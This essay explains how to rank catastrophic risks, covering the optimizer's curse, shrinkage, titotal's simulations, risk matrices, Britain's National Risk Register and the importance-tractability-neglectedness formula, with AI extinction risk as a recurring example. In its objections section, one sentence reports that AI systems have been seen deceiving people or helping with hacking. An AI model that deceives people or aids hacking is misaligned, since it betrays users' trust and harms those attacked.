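Suppose two diseases will each kill 10 people next year, and the estimate for each is equally likely to be 5 or 15. Each estimate is right on average. There are four equally likely results:

| Estimate for disease A | Estimate for disease B | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | 15 |
| 15 | 5 | 15 |
| 15 | 15 | 15 |

The higher estimate averages 12.5, which is 2.5 more deaths than either disease will cause.

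Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's two-option example and gives a short proof that ranking has this effect in general. The top-ranked danger has an estimate at least as high as that of the danger that is really the worst, and its true size is no greater. So its error (the estimate minus the true size) must be at least as large as the worst danger's. The worst danger's error averages zero, so the top-ranked danger's error must average zero or more.

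The effect grows with the number of options. If three options are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 85% of a standard deviation, a measure of the typical size of the errors. With ten, the figure is 154%.

The effect gets smaller when the options really differ, because errors are then less likely to change the order. Smith and Winkler originally overstated how quickly this happens. In their correction the next year (2007), they gave the example of three options spaced one standard deviation apart. The analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, but the average overestimate is still 54% of a standard deviation, rather than the 22% they first reported.

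Shared errors also weaken the effect. If the same mistake always pushes both disease estimates up or down together, the higher estimate is 5 half the time and 15 the other half, so it is right on average.

The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the problem lies in the estimate, not the decision. Someone who picks the option that looks best may be making the best possible choice but will still expect too much of it. Gelman agrees with a reader who compares this to the *winner's curse* in auctions. When several builders bid for a contract, the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost and may well lose money on the job.

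### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, because it moves the estimate towards what we would have expected before doing the analysis:

corrected estimate = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean)

w = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

The prior mean is the average for things of this kind. The prior variance measures how much the true values of such things differ, and the error variance measures how far estimates tend to be from the true values. A variance is the square of a standard deviation. We can take the estimate almost literally if w is close to 1, and should almost ignore it if w is close to 0.

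The blogger titotal works this out for imaginary charities in *The best cause will disappoint you*. Their true effects average zero lives saved per million dollars, with a standard deviation of 100. If the estimates have a standard error of 50, then w is 100²/(100² + 50²), or 0.8, and an estimate of 250 lives shrinks to 200. If the standard error is 200, w is 0.2 and the same estimate shrinks to 50.

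When all estimates are equally noisy and have the same prior, they shrink by the same proportion, so the order doesn't change and the top item is still the best choice. In a simulation of 30 equally noisy charities, titotal found that the top-ranked charity was the best slightly more than half the time, although its estimate was typically about 25% too high.

The order of a ranking can change when some estimates are noisier than others. A reader of Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box held 50 coins, and its label gave that exact number. The other nine held 45 each, but the reader set each label by rolling two 20-sided dice and adding the difference between them to 45. Those nine labels ran from 36 to 60, so someone who picked the box marked 60 would have got 45 coins instead of 50.

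In another of titotal's simulations, 15 charities had reliable estimates and 15 had estimates with errors four times as large. The two groups were equally good on average. A charity from the less reliable group had the highest raw estimate 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Funding the reliable charity with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives as funding the charity with the highest estimate overall. Shrinking all the estimates before ranking them did even better.

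### Karnofsky's argument about charity

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for applying this to good causes in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He was arguing against donors who multiplied several rough guesses together and gave to whichever charity scored highest. Suppose you can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but you guess wildly that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. By the donors' method, you should let the child drown to save the suit.

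Karnofsky's everyday example is a choice between a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second. The website BeerAdvocate used a formula that in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. Under that formula, a beer with three perfect reviews scores about 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores about 4.70. This is a form of shrinkage that uses the number of reviews to measure how reliable the average is.

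The same reasoning gives an answer to Pascal's mugging. Suppose the value of our actions has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A stranger promises that handing over some money will do X units of good, but the estimate is so rough that its standard error is also X. After shrinkage, the expected value is:

X / (X² + 1)

We have less reason to pay the mugger as the promise grows, because a promise of 10 units is worth about 0.1 and a promise of 1,000 units is worth about 0.001.

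That result depends on the shape of the prior. In a comment on the article, Toby Ord agreed with adjusting estimates towards a prior, but said that a normal or log-normal distribution was the wrong one for Pascal's mugger. These distributions make extreme values extraordinarily rare. If extreme values are more common, a large estimate should be adjusted downwards less. His objection matters for catastrophes because the dispute is about how common the extreme ones are.

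Choosing the prior's centre and spread is also hard. Karnofsky asked whether a charity that treats intestinal worms should start from the average for deworming charities, health charities or all charities, and admitted that he had none of those figures. One reader assumed that a published estimate of $100 per life saved described a charity at the edge of the top 5%. If cost-effectiveness varied by a factor of 10 across the middle 95% of charities, a typical one would save a life for about $260. If it varied by a factor of 10,000, a typical one would save a life for about $4,500.

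Karnofsky concluded that a formula with made-up inputs could be worse than informed intuition. That may be true for someone who has examined hundreds of charities, but nobody has comparable experience with human extinction.

GiveWell discounts some weak evidence. According to titotal, it multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming by 0.13 because the estimate rests almost entirely on follow-ups to a single experiment. GiveWell does not make a general correction for the optimizer's curse, and argues that its close scrutiny of charities already reduces the problem.

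### A worked example in powers of ten

Estimates of catastrophic risk can differ by factors of a thousand or more, so it makes sense to shrink the power of ten rather than the probability itself. On that scale, 1 in 10 is −1 and 1 in 1,000 is −3.

Suppose the threats that people propose have true probabilities centred on 1 in 100,000, with a standard deviation of one power of ten. About two thirds of them then lie between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. We have two estimates:

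- A speculative risk of 1 in 10, with a standard error of two powers of ten. The estimate could easily be a hundred times too high or too low.
- A well-studied risk of 1 in 1,000, with a standard error of half a power, or a factor of about 3.

For the speculative risk, w is 1²/(1² + 2²), or 0.2, and the corrected estimate is:

−5 + 0.2 × (−1 + 5) = −4.2, or about 1 in 16,000

For the well-studied risk, w is 1²/(1² + 0.5²), or 0.8:

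−5 + 0.8 × (−3 + 5) = −3.4, or about 1 in 2,500

The speculative risk looked a hundred times larger, and now it looks about six times smaller.

But these corrected figures are medians, and expected loss depends on the mean, which can be much higher. If a risk has a 90% chance of being 1 in a million and a 10% chance of being 1 in 100, its median is 1 in a million and its mean is about 1 in 1,000. Uncertainty raises the mean because the high possibilities add much more than the low ones subtract.

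In this model, the mean is 10^(1.15 × V) times the median, where V is the variance that remains after shrinkage:

V = (prior variance × error variance) / (prior variance + error variance)

V is 0.8 for the speculative risk, so its mean, 1 in 1,900, is about eight times its median. For the well-studied risk V is 0.2, and the mean is about 1 in 1,500. Expected loss depends on the mean, which is nearly the same for the two risks.

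The result also depends heavily on the prior. If the true probabilities have a spread of two powers of ten instead of one, the original order returns:

| | Speculative risk | Well-studied risk |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Median, if true risks have a spread of one power | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Mean, same spread | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Median, if true risks have a spread of two powers | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,300 |
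| Mean, same spread | about 1 in 23 | 1 in 700 |

(The figure of 1 in 23 counts any probability above 100% as 100%, since the model would otherwise allow impossible values.)

The two raw estimates are Ord's for AI and nuclear war. If his own margin of error, a factor of 3 (half a power of ten), is also right for AI, his 1 in 10 shrinks only to a median of about 1 in 63, and AI still ranks well above nuclear war. This method can reverse his order only if his figure for AI is far less reliable than he believes. The disagreement among forecasters makes that plausible, but even then the narrower prior leaves the two risks nearly tied on the mean.

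### A simulation of 100 threats

In June 2026, titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, applied the optimizer's curse to rankings of existential risks. The simulation has four steps:

1. The computer draws 100 true probabilities of extinction from a *power law*. The smallest possible value is 1 in 10 million, and threats ten times as dangerous are a tenth as common.
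2. It multiplies each by a random error. About 68% of the resulting estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth.
3. It ranks the estimates and compares the top one with the true probability of that threat.
4. It repeats this several thousand times.

In the median run, the top estimate was about 60,000 times too high. In one run, the top-ranked threat appeared to have a 6.64% chance of wiping out humanity, but its true chance was 0.00002%.

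The top estimate was about 1,000 times too high with 10 threats and about a million times too high with 1,000. Each extra power of ten in the standard error multiplied the overestimate by roughly 100. Even when the author made the simulated researcher underestimate the typical threat by a factor of 1,000, the top estimate was still about ten times too high. The overestimate disappeared only when he combined several favourable settings, including few threats and smaller errors.

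Using the median rather than the mean also makes the overestimate look larger. Suppose a threat in this model has an estimate of 1 in 100. Its true probability has a median of about 1 in 3 million but a mean of about 1 in 85,000, because there is a small chance that the threat really is large. Expected loss depends on the mean, so for that calculation the estimate is about 850 times too high, not about 30,000 times. That is still a huge error, but the headline figure of 30,000 is a poor guide to how far a government should cut its spending.

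Another version of the simulation compares 50 speculative threats with 50 well-studied ones, with the same distribution of true probabilities in each group. The standard error of the estimates is two powers of ten for the speculative threats and one for the well-studied threats. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-studied one but was really a quarter as dangerous. Because the estimates for well-studied threats were less noisy, ranking by them was a much better way to find the threats that really were dangerous.

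Ord's estimate for AI is only 100 times his estimate for nuclear war, so titotal suggests that Ord could reasonably consider nuclear war the bigger threat after a correction, if he also thought the AI estimate was much less certain. This would be a much better argument for looking elsewhere than naming a rival danger, because it gives a reason to trust one estimate less. It still depends on the model being roughly right.

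### Objections to the model

The most popular reply beneath the article was that its assumptions fully explained its result. In the simulation, nearly all the true probabilities lie between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, while the errors span about eight powers of ten. Because the errors vary so much more than the true probabilities, the ranking is bound to be mostly noise. The commenter thought the range of true probabilities was much too narrow and the range of errors probably too wide.

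In response, titotal reran the simulation with a wider range of true risks and a standard error of one and a half powers of ten. In one example, the most dangerous threat was about ten million times as dangerous as the least. The median overestimate was still more than 100-fold, so the curse doesn't depend on the original settings. But two fairly modest changes had cut the overestimate by a factor of several hundred, which makes the article much more convincing about the direction of the error than about its size.

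The power law has only indirect support. Earthquakes, floods, wars and terrorist attacks follow one over some range, which is why the author chose it. But those data cover small and large events of one kind, while a list of existential risks covers different kinds of threat. He admits this, and says that if his argument fails, the power-law assumption is probably the reason.

The assumed errors come from surveys. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, reports one in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. A spread that wide means many of the experts must be badly wrong, but it doesn't show how wrong their average is. A ministry would be more likely to use the average than to pick one expert at random.

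If four independent estimates each have a standard error of two powers of ten, the average of their powers of ten has a standard error of one power. In the worked example with the narrower prior, this would raise w from 0.2 to 0.5. A speculative risk with an average estimate of 1 in 10 would then have a median of about 1 in 1,000 and would again rank above the well-studied one.

Another critic argued that this had in effect happened with AI. Many people identified the danger from the arguments, often before anyone had ranked it against other risks, and it was later taken seriously by people such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Chinese academics from quite different intellectual traditions. On this view, nobody selected AI merely because it had the highest of a hundred random guesses.

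According to titotal's article, in 1999 Yudkowsky worried most about a war fought with nanotechnology, and he settled on AI a few years later. The article says his circle overlapped with the effective altruism movement, whose concern about AI then influenced everyone else. People ask for estimates of AI risk because others have ranked it so high, so even someone who has never ranked risks may have inherited the overestimate.

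It is hard to say which story is closer to the truth, because nobody has measured how much each person's estimate depended on the others'. People can learn of a danger from one another and still judge the arguments for themselves, so their shared history doesn't prove that they made the same mistake. But if the eminent supporters all found the same few arguments convincing, a list of their names doesn't prove that they reached their views independently.

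The same critic also complained that the simulated researcher never learns anything. Real researchers have watched AI systems become much more capable and have seen some of them deceive people or help with hacking. The author answers that evidence corrects errors reliably only when experiments can decide between theories, as drug trials can. No experiment directly tests the probability of extinction, and months of debate in the 2022 forecasting tournament changed few minds.

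Both are partly right, since the evidence so far bears on only some steps of the argument for extinction. Someone applying shrinkage to an estimate of AI risk today should therefore assume a smaller error than in 2005, but probably a larger one than for asteroids.

The fact that a threat came top of a ranking is information, and it can justify lowering our estimate of that threat even when we have learned nothing else about it. Similarly, a company that wins an auction learns that nobody else thought the prize was worth as much, and a sensible bidder allows for that before bidding.

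Lowering an expert's estimate may also repeat a correction the expert has already made. If they first thought the risk was 1 in 2, then lowered it to 1 in 10 because such fears are usually exaggerated, their estimate already includes some of the correction. For this reason, titotal thinks a further correction on top of GiveWell's deworming discount would be a mistake. He found no sign that people who estimate existential risks make a similar adjustment, but they could be doing it informally.

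One reader raised a more basic problem, which is that it isn't clear what prior to use for work on existential risk. Someone who has studied many health charities knows roughly what a typical one achieves, and can doubt a new one that claims to be a thousand times better. But if the average health charity is the wrong comparison for work on preventing extinction, we can't use it to shrink an estimate of what that work achieves. Smith and Winkler's formula is still correct, but we don't know which prior to put into it.

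The author does not want people to stop worrying about these threats. He thinks many are worth preventing even if they would never kill everyone, and that putting all our effort into one existential risk would be a mistake when we know so little. How widely to spread effort also depends on what additional work on each risk would achieve.

### When to study the uncertain risk first

A large error in the estimate of a risk can be a reason to investigate the risk before deciding what to do about it. Karnofsky similarly argued in 2011 that people most need to check an option when they value it far above the others on thin evidence, and that raw estimates give them no reason to do so.

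The *value of information* is how much better we can expect to do by learning something before we choose. Suppose a ministry can afford to halve one of two risks of extinction. The well-studied risk is 1 in 1,500. The speculative one has a 10% chance of being 1 in 200 and a 90% chance of being nothing at all, so its mean is 1 in 2,000. With a population of eight billion, the ministry's options are:

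| What the ministry does | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| Halves the speculative risk at once | 2.0 million |
| Halves the well-studied risk at once | 2.7 million |
| Studies the speculative risk first, with a study that is always right | 4.4 million |
| Studies it first, with a study that is right four times in five | 3.6 million |

Without a study, the ministry should work on the well-studied risk. With a perfect study, it would still do that nine times out of ten, but it would switch in the one case where the speculative risk was real. Halving that risk, if it is 1 in 200, would save 20 million lives in expectation. The study is therefore worth about 1.7 million expected lives, even though it will probably find that the speculative risk isn't real.

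Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, developed a method of this kind for global catastrophic risks and illustrated it with asteroids and other near-Earth objects. The method measures the value of research by how much more cost-effective it makes later spending, which avoids putting a price on each life. Real studies are never perfect, but Barrett concludes that even imperfect information could be very valuable, as the last row of the table suggests.

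One of titotal's critics defended work on AI risk by arguing that, even if the optimizer's curse is real, good research on a highly uncertain danger could change what many other people decide to work on. That is a good reason to pay for research, but it doesn't justify spending on prevention as though the high estimate were already correct.

A study is worthless to the ministry if no possible finding would change its choice. If the speculative risk could be at most 1 in 2,000, the ministry would work on the well-studied risk whatever the study found. A study can also take so long that the danger arrives before it is finished, or cost money that would otherwise have reduced a risk.

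The hardest case is a danger that research can't clarify, and if Garfinkel is right, the risks people worry about most may be of this kind. Before paying for a large research programme, a ministry could ask the researchers to name a result they might get within a year or two, and to say in advance how much it would change their estimate of the risk.

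## Ranking risks by probability, severity and tractability

Governments and companies with many dangers to rank usually begin with a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood along one axis and severity along the other. *Safety Risk Matrices*, guidance from Britain's Ministry of Defence, describes axes with three to eight bands each. Officials put each danger in a cell, and the cell's colour shows how urgently to deal with it. A matrix is quick to fill in, and people from different professions can discuss it without mathematics, but it can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

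### How a matrix gets the order wrong

Suppose a city uses this grid for accidents that could happen next year:

| | Fewer than 50 deaths | 50 deaths or more |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of 50% or more | Medium | High |
| Chance below 50% | Low | Medium |

It then rates three hazards:

| Hazard | Chance | Deaths | Expected deaths | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge collapse | 37% | 38 | 14.1 | Low |
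| Icy roads | 65% | 10 | 6.5 | Medium |
| Stadium fire | 5% | 70 | 3.5 | Medium |

The bridge gets the lowest rating, although its expected loss is more than twice that of the icy roads and four times that of the fire.

For each of these hazards, the percentage chance of occurring and the number of deaths it would cause add up to 75, so the deadlier ones are less likely. Those rated low have an expected loss above 12.5 deaths, and those rated medium have an expected loss of 12.5 or fewer. Anyone who used the ratings to judge whether a low or a medium hazard was worse would therefore always be wrong, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

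In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that risk matrices can be "worse than useless" when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that worse hazards tend to be rarer. He also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Very different risks can get the same rating, and two people can give the same risk opposite ratings. Cox concluded that the categories alone are not enough to allocate money well.

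Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, point out that a negative correlation between probability and severity is probably normal, because people have worked hardest to make the most serious accidents rare. They tested Cox's warning on 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were much rarer (a correlation of −0.81), and the "low" category covered a thousandfold range of risk. But the matrix's colours still ranked the real infections sensibly, and a reversal appeared only when the researchers generated extra data points that fitted the same pattern. They recommend letting a matrix inform a decision but not drive it.

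The researchers' risk estimates also depend on judgement. In their calculation, Epstein–Barr virus, which most adults carry without noticing, is 900 times as great a risk as HIV. About 90% of donors carried it, compared with one in a million for HIV, and the researchers judged HIV to be only 1,000 times as severe.

Some risk matrices have errors in their design. An article in the oil industry journal JPT reports that most of the published examples it examined were coloured inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. Wolters Kluwer, which sells safety software, suggests that people debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 should instead work out how an accident could happen and check that the controls against it are reliable. The company has an interest in that advice, but the advice seems right for a factory whose managers already know which accidents to worry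 about. A government facing dozens of unrelated dangers still has to compare them.

### Britain's National Risk Register

The UK Government's latest public ranking of national dangers, published in July 2026, covers 95 risks. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains the scoring. For each risk, officials first write a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then score the scenario's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, and experts from inside and outside government challenge the results.

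Impact covers seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, essential services, the economy and the environment. The bands for deaths below come from the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025), the previous edition:

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | 1–8 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 |
| 5 | above 25% | more than 1,000 |

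These bands are much better than the city's. Each is about five times the one before, so a hazard that is one band more likely and one band less deadly has roughly the same expected loss. But expected deaths can still differ about 25-fold within a single cell. A 1% chance of 41 deaths and a 5% chance of 200 both score 3 for probability and 3 for severity.

Officials assess accidents and natural hazards over five years but deliberate attacks over two, because threats from people change faster. A 5% chance over two years is about 12% over five if the yearly risk stays the same, so in any given year an attack is more likely than a flood with the same likelihood score.

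The register is least informative about the largest disasters. COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain but would get the same score for deaths as a disaster that killed 1,001. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 risk from AI this century, spread evenly, is about 0.5% over five years. That would score 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact, and the scores would not show that the harm was human extinction.

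Excluding extremes can also hide much of the expected loss. Suppose a pandemic has a 10% chance of killing 100,000 people and a 0.1% chance of killing 20 million. The worse version accounts for 20,000 expected deaths and the milder one for 10,000, but an official could reasonably exclude the worse one as too unlikely. Excluding it makes sense for deciding how many hospital beds to keep ready, which is the register's main purpose, but not for comparing catastrophes.

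The government deals separately with long-term dangers, or *chronic risks*, such as climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the effects of AI. They last appeared in the register in 2020. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, describes 26 of them but gives no probabilities. It explains that probabilistic methods work less well for problems that are "systemic and enduring". Officials instead gathered evidence, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks could affect one another.

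That is a fair reason, since climate change is already happening and has no obvious "chance of occurring within five years". But someone who reads both documents can't tell whether the next million pounds should go to AI or to floods. Departments do have to explain how chronic risks could worsen acute ones, so the register covers some of the danger from AI under cyber attacks.

A ranking can omit poorly understood risks. An official description of the scoring method, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), appears to treat a lack of evidence as a reason to exclude a risk. Such a rule would exclude many speculative risks even though no one had judged them to be small.

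In practice, officials sometimes include unknown threats. Before 2023 their pandemic scenario was based on influenza. In the 2026 edition they plan for "disease X", a pathogen nobody has identified, which could make half the population ill and has a 5–25% chance of arriving within five years. The government also prepares for consequences that many disasters share, such as mass casualties or a loss of power, so that its plans don't depend on predicting the cause.

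### The value of the next dollar

A ministry could not decide where to spend its money from a ranking by expected loss alone, even a perfect one. Ageing contributes to almost two thirds of ill health worldwide, according to 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, and very few institutes work on preventing its physical causes. But many scientists think ageing would be very hard to prevent, so a ministry that set its budget by the size of each problem could spend most of its money on ageing and achieve little.

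80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, uses a formula that also includes what more effort would achieve. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the idea around 2013, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the quantitative version in 2014:

good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % more resources) × (% more resources / extra dollar)

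The three brackets are:

- *Importance*, the good done by removing one percent of the problem. For a risk, the whole problem is the expected loss.
- *Tractability*, the percentage of the problem removed by a one percent increase in resources.
- *Neglectedness*, the percentage that one extra dollar adds to existing resources. A dollar doubles a budget of $1 but adds only a millionth of a percent to a budget of $100 million.

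Multiplying the three fractions gives the good done per extra dollar, because "% of problem solved" and "% more resources" each appear on the bottom of one fraction and the top of the next, so they cancel. Suppose that removing 1% of a danger saves 50 lives, a 1% larger budget removes 0.1% of the danger, and $1 million adds 2% to the budget. An extra $1 million then saves 50 × 0.1 × 2 = 10 lives.

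The formula is true by definition, so it can't improve a bad estimate. It is useful because people often find the three parts easier to judge separately. Someone who has no idea how many lives a million dollars of research would save may still be able to say how bad the disaster would be, what the world already spends on it, and roughly how much doubling that spending would help.

### Why people count in doublings

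80,000 Hours measures tractability by what would happen if spending doubled. This works best if returns are *logarithmic*, meaning that each doubling of spending removes about the same amount of the problem. Going from $10 million to $20 million then achieves about as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion, although the second increase costs a hundred times as much.

In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt explains why returns might follow this pattern. Suppose a field contains 30 equally valuable problems, of which ten cost $1 million each to solve, ten cost $10 million each and ten cost $100 million each. If people solve the cheapest first, the first ten cost $10 million in total, the next ten cost $100 million and the last ten cost $1 billion. Each group of ten does as much good as the one before it but costs ten times as much.

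The argument assumes that difficulty varies enormously, that harder problems aren't generally more valuable, and that no single discovery matters far more than the rest. It is also only approximate. In one of Cotton-Barratt's models, people work on 100 problems at once, each 5% harder than the last. If returns were exactly logarithmic, doubling the total work from 1,000 units to 2,000 would halve the value of the next unit. In the model, that value falls only by a factor of about 1.4.

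He warns that the approximation can fail at the beginning and end of a field. A reader of *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (Kwa, 2022) gives the example of a COVID-19 vaccine. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing directly, because neither sum could have paid for distributing a vaccine to billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a real difference. Kwa's own exception is a pile of rubbish in a back yard, where each truckload costs about the same to remove until the pile is gone.

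### A worked comparison

Suppose a ministry has an extra $10 million to spend on one of two risks. Severity is in arbitrary units, and the loss removed by doubling spending on a risk is its expected loss multiplied by its tractability.

| | Well-studied risk | Speculative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% | 1% |
| Severity | 100 | 500 |
| Expected loss | 10 | 5 |
| Already spent | $10 billion | $50 million |
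| Share removed by doubling | 10% | 2% |
| Loss removed by doubling | 1 | 0.1 |
| Increase from an extra $10 million | 0.1% | 20% |
| That increase as a fraction of a doubling | 0.00144 | 0.263 |
| Loss removed by the extra $10 million | 0.00144 | 0.0263 |

With logarithmic returns, a 20% increase counts as log₂(1.2), or 0.263 of a doubling, and a 0.1% increase as log₂(1.001), or 0.00144. The extra money therefore does about 18 times as much good on the speculative risk.

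The well-studied risk is larger, as someone who calls it the real threat would say, and it is easier to reduce in percentage terms. The extra $10 million should still go to the speculative risk, because so little money has gone to it that $10 million makes a noticeable difference.

This advantage would disappear once total spending on the speculative risk reached $1 billion, because the next dollar would then do equal good on either risk. So the calculation supports raising spending on the speculative risk to as much as twenty times its current level, which would still be a tenth of spending on the well-studied one. The calculation applies only to modest additions to a budget, because very large projects can change how much good other projects do.

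The answer reverses if the estimated probability of the speculative risk is more than about 18 times too high, meaning the true probability is below roughly 1 in 1,800. Correcting the estimate for noise could lower it by more than a factor of 18 or by much less, depending on the prior.

An error in severity or tractability changes the result as much as an equal error in probability. If the speculative risk's probability is five times too high and its tractability four times too high, the combined error is 20-fold. That is more than its 18-fold advantage, so the well-studied risk ranks higher. 80,000 Hours would treat an advantage of that size as a close call. The charity scores problems on a scale where two points mean a factor of ten, and has reasonable confidence in a ranking only when the gap is at least four points, a factor of 100. The gap here is about 2.5 points.

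### Objections to the formula

The 2% for the speculative risk is probably the least reliable number in the table. 80,000 Hours says tractability is typically the hardest factor to score because it requires predicting the future. Health officials can use the results of past malaria spending to estimate what more money would achieve. No such record exists for preventing human extinction by AI, and it is difficult even to say what would count as removing 2% of the danger.

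Kwa replies that tractability usually varies much less than people fear. He assumes that doubling the resources spent on a typical problem gives a 10% chance of solving it. If a problem were ten times less tractable, even ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, would give only about a 10% chance. He thinks most problems that people can solve in theory are easier than that. For example, he thinks humanity would have a much better than 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars with 1,000 times the resources.

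*Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* gives similar figures. Doubling the resources might remove 10–100% of an easy problem and only 1% of a slow one. If that range holds for the speculative risk, the error in the 2% tractability estimate is probably smaller than the error in the 1% probability. In the worked comparison, the speculative risk's tractability would have to fall to about 0.11% for the well-studied risk to rank higher.

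But Kwa makes exceptions for problems that may be impossible and for those that nobody knows how to approach. He quotes Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, who said that time travel, teleportation and antigravity were not important problems because "we do not have an attack". One of Kwa's readers pointed out that some AI safety researchers have said much the same about the core of their own problem. If they are right, the ministry should first spend new money on looking for an approach, and expect a low return until someone finds one.

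Work on a poorly understood risk can also make it worse. Another reader cites Luke Muehlhauser's view that almost all the AI governance measures he examines are as likely to do harm as good. Suppose that doubling the budget has a 60% chance of removing 5% of a risk and a 40% chance of adding 2.5% to it. On average it removes 2%, as in the table. If harm and benefit were equally likely and equally large, the average would be zero, and there would be no reason to spend the money, however large the danger. A ministry that can't tell which measures help should pay for research to find out before expanding any of them.

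Another objection is that people count the same advantage twice. Someone might call a risk tractable because nobody has yet done the easy work, then give it more credit for being neglected. The exact definitions prevent this if people follow them. Tractability measures how much progress would come from doubling the budget, and only neglectedness takes the budget's size into account. People double-count when they judge tractability by what $10 million would achieve, because that already depends on how small the current budget is.

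The definition of the problem has to stay the same too. A ministry that counted the deaths from all pandemics but only the spending on one vaccine would make vaccine research look far more neglected than it is. Defining a problem too narrowly can also make it look neglected. Anti-poverty work gets a lot of money, but one particular poor person may have received none, so helping that person would count as completely neglected and the formula would divide by zero. To avoid such results, 80,000 Hours assumes that the world spends at least $1 million on any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise. The charity agrees that when researchers have measured what different programmes achieve per dollar, it makes sense to compare those results directly.

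The severity figures depend on whether they include future people. Suppose a severity of 500 stands for the death of all eight billion people alive, and 100 for 1.6 billion deaths from which humanity would recover. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people if humanity stays on Earth. Counting each of them like a person alive today makes extinction about 1.25 million times worse. The speculative risk would then rank higher unless its estimated probability were more than 20 million times too high, and no realistic evidence about the well-studied risk could change the ranking.

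Cremer and Kemp object to building such a view into risk assessment, because few people hold it. In a survey they cite, less than a quarter of philosophers identified with *consequentialism*, the family of theories that judge actions by their results, and only some of those would count possible future people in this way. They accept that an unpopular view can still be correct. A ministry can partly avoid the dispute by doing the calculation with and without future people. In the worked comparison, the speculative risk ranks higher both times, so the ministry doesn't have to settle the dispute. If the two rankings differed, it should tell the public that its choice depended on a moral judgement.

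The last objection is that a small budget may be a sign that a problem is hopeless. One of Kwa's readers considered funding work to help people adapt to extreme heat but could not find any organizations to give to. The same reader points out that a brilliant plan to reduce air pollution in China could fail because of rules on foreign funding. The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that effective altruists give too much weight to how neglected a problem is.

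80,000 Hours agrees that neglect is a good sign only if other people have bad reasons for it. People not yet born can't vote or buy anything, for instance, so governments and companies have little incentive to protect them. If twenty competent funders have studied a problem and decided not to fund work on it, that is much more worrying than if nobody has studied it. A ministry could ask the funders why they turned it down.

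Official budgets can also miss relevant work. For example, biomedical researchers contribute to slowing ageing even when they are studying something else. If companies were already spending nearly $1 billion on work that reduced the speculative risk just as effectively, the ministry's $10 million would have no advantage there. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct spending and lowers its tractability score to account for indirect spending.

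Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, expects more people to work on existential risks later, and argues that, other things being equal, people today should favour risks that might arrive early. Later workers will have time to deal with a danger that is fifty years away, but one that could arrive in five years may get only the work that people do now.

### When nobody trusts the probabilities

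Some people would rather choose without using a probability, and one way to do that is the principle of *precaution*. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is a sensible answer to anyone who wants proof before acting. Stricter versions of the principle would ban an activity until its supporters had shown that it was safe.

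The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strict version of the precautionary principle can forbid every option, because every option carries some risk. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany sped up the closure of its nuclear power stations. This reduced the danger of a meltdown, but the country burned more coal than it otherwise would have, and pollution from coal kills people every year. The strict version would count against both the reactors and the coal. The mild version avoids this problem by asking for cost-effective measures, but people need some idea of how probable a harm is to judge which measures are cost-effective. A ministry facing ten threats can't use either version to decide which to deal with first.

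Another method is *minimax regret*. Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best option would have been in the same circumstances. The ministry finds the largest regret each option could cause and picks the option for which that figure is smallest. Suppose a danger may or may not be real, and these are the total costs of each response, including any damage, in billions of dollars:

| Response | Cost if not real | Cost if real | Largest regret |
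|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 85 |
| Modest programme | 2 | 22 | 7 |
| Full programme | 10 | 15 | 10 |

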